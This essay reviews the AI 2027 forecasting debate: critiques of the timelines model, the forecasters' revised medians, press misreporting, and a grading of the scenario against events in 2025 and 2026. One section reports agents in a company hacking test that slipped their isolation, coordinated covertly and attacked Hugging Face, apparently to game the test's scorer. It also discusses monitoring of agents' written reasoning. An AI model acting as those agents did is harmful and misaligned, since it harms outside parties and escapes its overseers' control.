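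A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* stated titotal's advice more exactly. Instead of trusting one set of probabilities, a cautious person could consider every set that seems plausible and choose the plan whose worst result across all of them is the least bad. This is a respectable decision rule, and it explains how someone could rationally refuse to act on a single forecast. The reader still thought that building a model was better than not building one, because it narrows the range a cautious person has to consider.

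Someone who works on AI governance wrote the most practical reply. He admired the technical critique but thought it was aimed at the wrong people, because far more people ignore AI than overreact to it. He argued that staying in one's present job is also a bet on how AI will go, and that in his own field there may be no plan that works under every timeline. A person who expects AGI in a few years might go straight into state politics, while one who expects it in 30 might spend a decade gaining expertise in a federal agency. Someone who tried to do both could end up doing neither well.

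That is a good argument for having a probability, and it shows when the errors in the April model mattered. Suppose somebody would change careers if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 20%. The faulty model gave 55% and the corrected one 30%, so they would change careers on either estimate. Somebody with a 40% threshold would have done so only because of the bug and the other faults. Anyone who doubted the accelerating curve could have ended up nearer 10%, below both thresholds.

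The governance writer also thought that saving less, or putting off having children, for a few years was a fair hedge against short timelines. Savings can recover, but a couple in their late thirties may no longer be able to have children if they wait. For choices like that, titotal's warning about actions that could "blow up in your face" deserves more weight than the model's defenders gave it.

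## Forecasts that moved later, August 2025 to January 2026

By the time the team answered titotal in December 2025, its two lead forecasters had been moving their dates later for months. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028, when AI 2027 came out, to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Some newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had taken back a prediction, which he had never made, that the world would end in 2027.

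### The medians and their milestones

Lifland collected the figures in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AGI there means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For coding, the team had switched from the superhuman coder to an easier milestone, the automated coder. An AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

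| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| July 2025 | AGI | No new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | No new figure |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
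| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

The AGI rows are only roughly comparable, because Lifland later grouped old remarks under one definition. For example, Kokotajlo's figure for April 2025 is the date Alexander gave for the intelligence explosion. Wording can also greatly affect these forecasts. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

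Kokotajlo's view changed more than the coding rows show. His earlier forecast was for a superhuman coder and his later one was for an automated coder, which is easier to build. If his view hadn't changed, the second forecast should have given an earlier date, but the date it gave was more than a year later.

The expected wait for AGI also grew. Lifland counts a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year. On that basis, Kokotajlo expected AGI in a little over three years when AI 2027 came out and, nine months later, in almost five. Lifland's expected wait went from about six years to nine.

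The timelines model behind AI 2027 had moved Kokotajlo's forecast later, from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025. He said the benchmarks and gaps argument had convinced him, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland's forecast had moved earlier, from 2035 to 2032 and then 2031, largely because the model gave shorter timelines than he expected. After Johnson and titotal found faults in the model, he moved to 2033, and early results from a replacement model brought him back to 2035, his mid-2024 forecast. His later forecasts therefore seem to reflect the correction of a faulty model more than a discovery that AI progress was slow.

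Events played some part in the changes. In July 2025 Lifland also cited "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. Kokotajlo gave his August figure after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view of the timelines he broadly shared.

FutureSearch's forecasters had been the most sceptical of those who worked on the timelines. Their overall median for the superhuman coder had been 2033, three years after Lifland's. On 2 October, Schwarz and colleagues added a note to their April article explaining that they were preserving it in its original form, which lets readers check the forecast against events. By January 2026 Lifland's median for the easier coding milestone was early 2032, so he had moved most of the way towards their forecast. This doesn't show that FutureSearch was right, because nobody had yet observed the event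 that either side was forecasting.

### The dispute of November 2025

In November Kokotajlo wrote on X that "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He also said he was telling people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as an admission of defeat. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, that it was never going to arrive in Donald Trump's second term, and that the United States had built its national policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. By Marcus's account, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry too and felt somebody had sold him "a bill of goods".

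Marcus's point about the decade is narrowly defensible. A median around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then, and slightly lower odds if the decade ends with 2029. But he used Kokotajlo's estimate to support a certainty that Kokotajlo didn't share. Kokotajlo hadn't ruled out AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a median of 2030 leaves plenty of probability for earlier years.

His claim about national policy is harder to assess. He believed that the White House was guided by a few popular podcasts, which had welcomed AI 2027 and wouldn't let him reply. That may be true of some officials, but he cited no decision that depended on the date 2027, and the boom in datacentres had begun before the scenario came out. Krishnan's annoyance, as Marcus reports it, would be understandable if he had read the title as a firm prediction. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years,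 which is a reason to revise a plan rather than drop it.

On 22 November the AI Futures Project team added a paragraph near the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that nobody on the team knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been "our modal (most likely) year", and that their medians had been somewhat later. "Our" slightly overstated the team's agreement, since Alexander had presented 2027 in April as Kokotajlo's mode, and in one version of Lifland's simulation the most likely year was 2026.

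### How the AI Futures Model works

The team announced the AI Futures Model on 30 December. It covers both the time until coding is automated and the takeoff afterwards, which the team had forecast separately in April.

METR had extended its time horizon trend by plotting horizons against the date and continuing the line, which works only if everything that drives progress keeps growing at the same pace. The new model relates the horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. A forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder needs, and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce it. The model then estimates when a leading company will have that much.

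Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows 2.5-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling takes 4.8 months and ten doublings take about four years. If shortages of chips or money cut the growth to fivefold a year, the same ten doublings take 5.7 years. Extrapolating the horizon against calendar time would miss this delay, and would also miss the speedup if AI accelerated research on algorithms and made effective compute grow faster.

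The first stage of the model ends when an AI qualifies as an automated coder. This stage starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, for the help AI gives researchers, and for the chance that later doublings come more easily. To qualify, an AI must replace all of a project's human coders and keep the project moving at least as fast as they would without AI, while using only 5% of the company's compute.

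In the next stage, AI's research taste improves until there is a superhuman AI researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good that taste already is when coding becomes automated, how quickly it improves, and how much the faster coding helps when experiments still have to wait for chips.

In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. As in the arguments over r, the outcome depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

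In the April 2025 takeoff model, each doubling of AI's research speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Lifland's central inputs and counting only improvements in research taste, the ratio is about 1.2. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take a little over eight months at 0.7 and about 22 months at 1.2. Growth in computing power and better coding also shorten the takeoff in the new model, but an intelligence explosion no longer happens by default. In 38% of simulations, taste alone makes the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model.

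Most of this change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The team based it on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This is a better basis than a survey of eight friends, but it assumes that taste will improve the way those other skills did. The team also still had to estimate how much better a top researcher's choices are than an ordinary researcher's.

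### Why full coding automation moved three to five years later

With Lifland's central inputs, the old time horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the trend accelerated and September 2028 if it grew steadily. The new one puts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project split the larger gap, of about five years, into these parts:

| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
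| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have more than one cause. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. But researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so faster research reaches the hard problems sooner, and some of the gain fades. The team admitted it hadn't noticed this assumption. The new model also expects early AI systems to help less. Half of that difference comes from the multiplier bug that titotal exposed, and the other half from a formula that was too optimistic even without the bug.

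The rows on staff and compute address Johnson's complaint that the old simulation did not model shortages of either. The team's view is also now closer to that of critics like Newman, who had argued that waiting for experiments would limit the gains from faster coding.

New evidence played a smaller part. About 0.6 years of the five came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected, and that figure left out a strong 50% time-horizon result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison also starts from the April 2025 version, although Lifland's own revision had moved that model's median to 2029 by May. The "three to five years" therefore mostly reflects error in the first model, part of which had been public for months.

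The new model is better built, but its dates still depend heavily on whether growth is assumed to accelerate or stay steady, which data can't settle. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with steady growth and changed nothing else, the forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034, a change as large as the difference between the old model and the new one. Steady growth gave 2030 if he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling at the faster recent rate of about every four months. He was also unsure whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that setting the requirement from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

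Kokotajlo expected growth in time horizons to fall back towards its older rate because of what lay behind the recent speed-up. Around 2024, companies began using much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. They can't keep increasing that at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, which fits this explanation better than the idea that time horizons were about to rise much faster.

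He also used revenue as a rough check. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years at that rate would bring their annual revenue to roughly $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team called the method partly silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, and gave it only some weight.

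### What the forecasters made of their own model

Neither man adopted the model's output unchanged. Lifland's inputs gave an automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his overall median to 2032 because he thought a shortage of useful training data might cause delays that the model leaves out, and he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, from his simulation's 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. He gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

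He adjusted the takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60% because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds its own chips or automates the wider economy. As a result, his AGI median was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, even though his coding median was about 1.5 years later.

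The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the last five. His 2021 forecast had rested almost entirely on intuition, but he decided that this one was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He did put more probability on very early and very late dates, with 9% for "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% for no AGI even in 2050. He still expected much the same events as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later, but without one company so far ahead.

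He deserves credit for letting a calculation overrule a hunch that had served him well. But it's odd to defer to a model whose result moves by five years when one uncertain curve changes. He didn't trust it much either, and said only that there was no single method he trusted more. He also said he had some private information pointing towards shorter timelines, and planned to look again within a few months. By April 2026 both men had moved their forecasts part of the way back.

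### The coverage in January 2026

The Guardian reported the change in early January, and the Irish Examiner reprinted its article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the article, the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Other outlets repeated the story less carefully. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), the business magazine Inc claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted "the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario itself, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills humanity in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030.

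Coverage also misreported the reasons for the change. The Guardian had quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, as saying that many people were pushing their timelines out as they saw how "jagged" AI's abilities were. Bug's Croatian article *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027") presented Murray's general remark as the main reason Kokotajlo changed his mind. Most of the shift in the model had come from correcting how it treated AI's help with research.

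The team published its clarification later in January. It objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and AI Futures Project also listed *The world has a few more years* in the Washington Post. It made three complaints:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- Every outlet except Inc compared the old mode with a date from the new model, run once with every input at its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
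- The same four outlets treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

The middle complaint matters most because it affects how large the change looks. Moving from 2027 to the early 2030s sounds like a delay of four or five years, but the median moved by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo's AGI date and three and a half for Lifland's. The coding medians moved by less than two years each, though the new ones are for an easier milestone. Readers of these articles would therefore have overestimated how much the authors had changed their minds.

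#### Is the complaint fair?

The team's criticism of Inc is plainly fair, but the Guardian deserves more credit than the team gave it. Its article called 2027 a "most likely" guess, said that some of the authors had longer timelines, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were longer than 2027 at publication. The Guardian's mistake was in the comparison, and it was easy to make because the team's own announcement said that the new model put coding automation three to five years later than the old one.

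The Guardian's readers also had a much better excuse than the team allowed. It kept the year in AI 2027's title after Kokotajlo's median moved. On its website, AI Futures Project called the scenario "our best guess". A box about 2027 described the year's progress, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, as "roughly our median guess". That phrase probably refers to the pace of the takeoff once it begins, but a reader could easily take it as a median date.

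Journalists weren't the only ones to blur the terms. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that Kokotajlo called 2027 a "central estimate", which normally means roughly the median, although his median had been 2028. Lifland was relaxed about the difference in an August 2026 interview with AXRP, saying that the team had tried to write what it thought most likely and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

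The true medians were public, but a reader of the main story had to look elsewhere to find them. Alexander gave Kokotajlo's on launch day, the timelines supplement listed the others, and Kokotajlo told Douthat in May 2025 that his guess was by then more like 2028. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians, or its new mode, "very prominently". Outlets that wanted to compare medians with medians, or modes with modes, would have had to collect the figures themselves.

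The team was right about the statistics and right to correct the record, but it bears a good part of the blame for the confusion. Someone who names a forecast after its most likely year should expect people to remember that year and notice when it changes. The team could easily have printed the medians under the title in April 2025, but it did something like that only on 22 November. A reader of the clarification suggested adopting fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, as intelligence analysts do. That would help with vague words, but the confusion here arose mostly because people were comparing different numbers.

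The corrections don't seem to have spread widely. A member of the team said in a comment under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Another commenter advised them to write directly to the journalists and their editors.

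## Checking the scenario against 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, the period covered by the first chapters of AI 2027 had passed, and the team was among the first to check the scenario's predictions. On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it described, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they added a note revising the figure to about 75%.

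### How the authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, its valuation reaches $500 billion by June, but it actually reached that figure in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so it happened at about 0.33 times the scenario's pace. Revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 compared with a predicted $18 billion.

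Other scores depend heavily on the starting point. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. In the LessWrong discussion that tdo (2025) started in *tdko's Shortform*, Aaron Staley put the record when the scenario was published at about 64%. Measured from 64%, AI made half the predicted gain. Eleven days after the grading, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the hardest ones had faulty tests.

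The speedup that AI gives to software research scored 17%. An AI 2027 author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman's blog, that the number is low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 came out before METR's study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team thought AI was making research 10% faster in early 2025 and would make it 40% faster by December, when the truth was 2% rising to 15%. The speedup would have gained 5 of the predicted 30 points, or 17%, measured from the assumed start, but 13 points, or 43%, measured from the true start.

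#### Why 65% and not 75%

In the February post, the 15 numerical predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to score each category of prediction and then combine the category scores, which gives 58% to 66%.

If the seven compute predictions had scored exactly 1, the other eight would have averaged about 0.53, so the choice of method matters a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends the choice in its footnotes, explaining that the team is mostly unsure how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce, and that capability can be tracked directly. That reasoning is sensible, though the method also made the scenario look less accurate.

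Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace multiplier gives a new date for takeoff. In the scenario, takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At July's 75%, the unadjusted calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The July figure deserves less weight than February's because it came from what the authors called preliminary analysis, with no breakdown.

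#### Marking their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the predictions, interpreted them and scored them. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical scores, so anyone can check those, but their verdicts on the rest of the story are more subjective. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then Grok called itself MechaHitler. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this "a potential counterexample" but leave the grade open, because a footnote in the scenario limited the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. A stricter grader would probably have marked the prediction wrong.

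Some of the correct predictions were easy. Alexander and his co-authors admit that their description of how companies train a model on written rules was already true when they published it. A better prediction was that assistants that order food or manage a budget would struggle to find users, while coding agents would change programming. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) independently reached much the same conclusion, citing the poor uptake of AI web browsers and the enormous progress in coding.

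Outsiders weren't always harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario. AI 2027's mistakes also resemble those of other forecasters. Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. It added that someone could also have long timelines because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about human-level AI, which is close to the argument over METR's chart.

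### METR's horizons beside the scenario's curve

At the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was progressing at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the team had published on the website. The scenario was therefore on schedule compared with the team's model, but about 50% too fast compared with the published curve.

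| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| AI 2027's published graph, end of 2025 | | 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, on METR's new tasks, November 2026 | About a working week | |
| Central run of the April 2025 model, end of 2026 | | About 3 working weeks |

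The 2026 figures are much less certain than they look, because METR's original test set had few very long tasks and the best models could do nearly all the tasks in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought that forecast was far too low, though she told readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When Mythos Preview reached the top of the measurable range in May, METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

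METR answered with a longer and more varied set of tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote both that paper and AI 2027's timelines forecast, so the measurement isn't entirely independent of the scenario. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

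That is very fast, but it's behind the scenario. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If Astra's one-week horizon is a 50% figure and the same ratio holds, its 80% horizon is about ten hours, and one more doubling by the end of 2026 would bring the record to about 20 hours. The central run needs about 120 hours by then. At 3.6 months per doubling, actual progress would be about nine months behind. Progress could be on pace at the end of 2025 and behind a year later because the scenario's doubling times keep getting shorter, while METR's mostly haven't. The team's newer model, set to follow the same schedule, requires a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, which would leave actual progress much further behind.

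Some critics of the chart don't think any of this matters much. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that people can learn nothing about reliability from a 50% success rate, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complained that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also quoted METR's list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can mark them all, few carry a penalty for mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. The AI Futures Project accepts that the trend has flaws but calls it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

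Results from METR's new tasks give the critics some support. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The AI 2027 scenario requires AI to choose experiments better than the best researchers by autumn 2027, and this ability looks the weakest.

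### Naam's company data

Ramez Naam, a novelist and clean-energy investor, thinks people should stop arguing about benchmarks and look at what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI had begun to publish how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths without help, and Google followed. In September, Naam read the first OpenAI figures as flat. In November, with more data, he calculated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

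Naam's estimate of the benchmark horizon for the same models is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he puts the original AI 2027 curve more than 100 times too high. He had already raised OpenAI's number to allow for broken tools and for researchers who give the AI vague or impossible tasks. METR has long said that its task lengths assume a skilled newcomer, and that an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the benchmark horizon by ten still leaves it about three times too high for OpenAI and four times too high for Google. Naam also argued that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the scenario.

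He calls the forecasters honest and competent, and correctly notes that the AI 2027 team had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. FutureSearch had put that gap at the centre of its own forecast. So the size of the gap is a serious problem for the 2027 date but doesn't contradict anything the team claimed. The slow growth would be a bigger problem, since a fixed gap only adds a fixed number of doublings.

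#### Which success rate?

The best reply to Naam is in the same OpenAI data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR finds a horizon by assuming that the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Applying this to OpenAI's two groups, and treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough result:

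| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation Naam is right that the 80% horizon barely moved. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. AI got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. A line through two points gives only rough estimates, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well outside the data. Still, the calculation shows that the claim that "real-world progress is slow" depends on which success rate one picks.

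The higher success rate matters for the superhuman coder, which has to replace engineers. The results by type of work are also discouraging, since agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. A 50% success rate may be enough for an AI that helps researchers who check its work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. People can be wrong about this, as METR found when programmers believed AI had sped them up although it had slowed them down.

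OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The data exaggerate the gains if researchers learned to delegate what agents do well, and understate them if researchers began delegating more ambitious tasks.

How much AI speeds up overall progress is a better test of the scenario than any success rate, and the companies differ on this measure. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). That is about 17% faster, which isn't an explosion. At Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's own index was rising 1.9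 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam replied that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the change by higher spending. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

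Naam makes a strong case against treating METR's chart as a direct measure of AI's usefulness. His case against a fast takeoff is weaker, because he measures how often AI can work alone, and Anthropic's numbers may show that AI is already speeding up research even though it can't reliably work alone.

### Three of Alexander's claims

In his takeaways post of April 2025, Alexander made several predictions of his own. Three of them can be checked, at least partly.

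#### Hacking would alarm governments first

This prediction has held up well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that by early December the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and hacking, though he thought the situation was still unclear.

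Government rules and company safeguards did address biology first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High risk for hacking. But these were precautions, and a reader of the grading post pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger. No biological event in 2026 caused anything like the reaction to Hugging Face.

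Alexander was less right about what would follow. He had expected hackers with AI tools to frighten governments, but the most alarming incident came from agents acting without instructions in a company's own test. He also expected officials to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners. In September the White House had the leading companies sign an accord officially described as "morally binding" (Mowshowitz, *AI #188*), but it is voluntary, unlike government controls on uranium.

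#### Open models would stay a year or two behind

This looks wrong, because Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capability index, puts the gap between the best open model and the leader at about four months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best open model can manage tasks a bit under half as long as the leader's. A one-year gap would make them a tenth as long, and a two-year gap about a hundredth.

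Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because their developers have an incentive to optimise for the published tests. In writing about the December cryptography news, Mowshowitz still assumed that American companies' closed models had a large lead. But even an eight-month gap would weaken Alexander's argument that the intelligence explosion would be over before open models caught up, because nine months pass in the scenario between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. With a four-month gap, other people would have their own superhuman coders by July 2027, before Agent-4 exists.

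The conclusion could still hold if the leaders' research accelerates so much that a four-month gap becomes an enormous difference in ability. It now depends entirely on that acceleration, whereas in 2025 Alexander could also rely on the gap itself.

#### Companies would face a choice about readable reasoning

Alexander hoped that researchers would think of AI 2027 and refuse to let models reason in neuralese. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't adopt neuralese until March 2027, so it's too early to tell whether they will. So far the leading companies seem to have kept written reasoning. The monitoring described in OpenAI's 2026 reports depends on reading what its agents write as they work, which would be impossible with neuralese.

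The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of Alexander's idea that older models could read other AIs' messages and raise the alarm in time. METR could study the agents' reasoning and messages afterwards, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked. But nobody read the messages in time to stop the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Alexander's plan needs a monitor that reads everything as it happens and can interrupt, a practical requirement to which he gave only a sentence.

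### What has happened in the plot, and what hasn't

AI that speeds up AI research, which drives the scenario, exists in some form. In April, Observer described the loop of coding agents helping to build better coding agents as "now structurally visible". In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI by early 2026 and four times as fast by March 2027. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic measures overall progress, about half of which comes from algorithms. If all of the speedup came from AI improving algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.8 times as fast (0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 = 1.9), which would put Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule. METR attributes only most of the speedup to AI, and Naam disputes even that, so AI's effect on algorithmic progress is probably smaller.

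OpenAI has also faced a mild version of the scenario's decision over Agent-4. In September it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a much weaker model than Agent-4, because of what Mowshowitz called alignment failures. OpenAI's own tests had exposed the model's faults, whereas in the scenario the leaders hesitate until a leak forces a vote. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 18 November.

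No company has the clear lead that AI 2027 predicted. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals by late 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate a lead of zero to two months. One reader told AI Futures Project that even this estimate was too high, since different companies were ahead at different things and the authors hadn't named the leader. The reader also thought that the public was getting the best coding agents within about a month, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain makes great progress with models nobody else can use. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

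Max Harms predicted a close race in his 2025 review, and so far he has been right. A close race matters for the rest of the plot, because a company one month ahead can't slow down for four months without falling behind its American competitors as well as China. In the slowdown ending, the president solves this by giving OpenBrain the other companies' computers, but with several companies level, it isn't obvious which one he would choose.

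## Forecasts that moved back to 2027, April to December 2026

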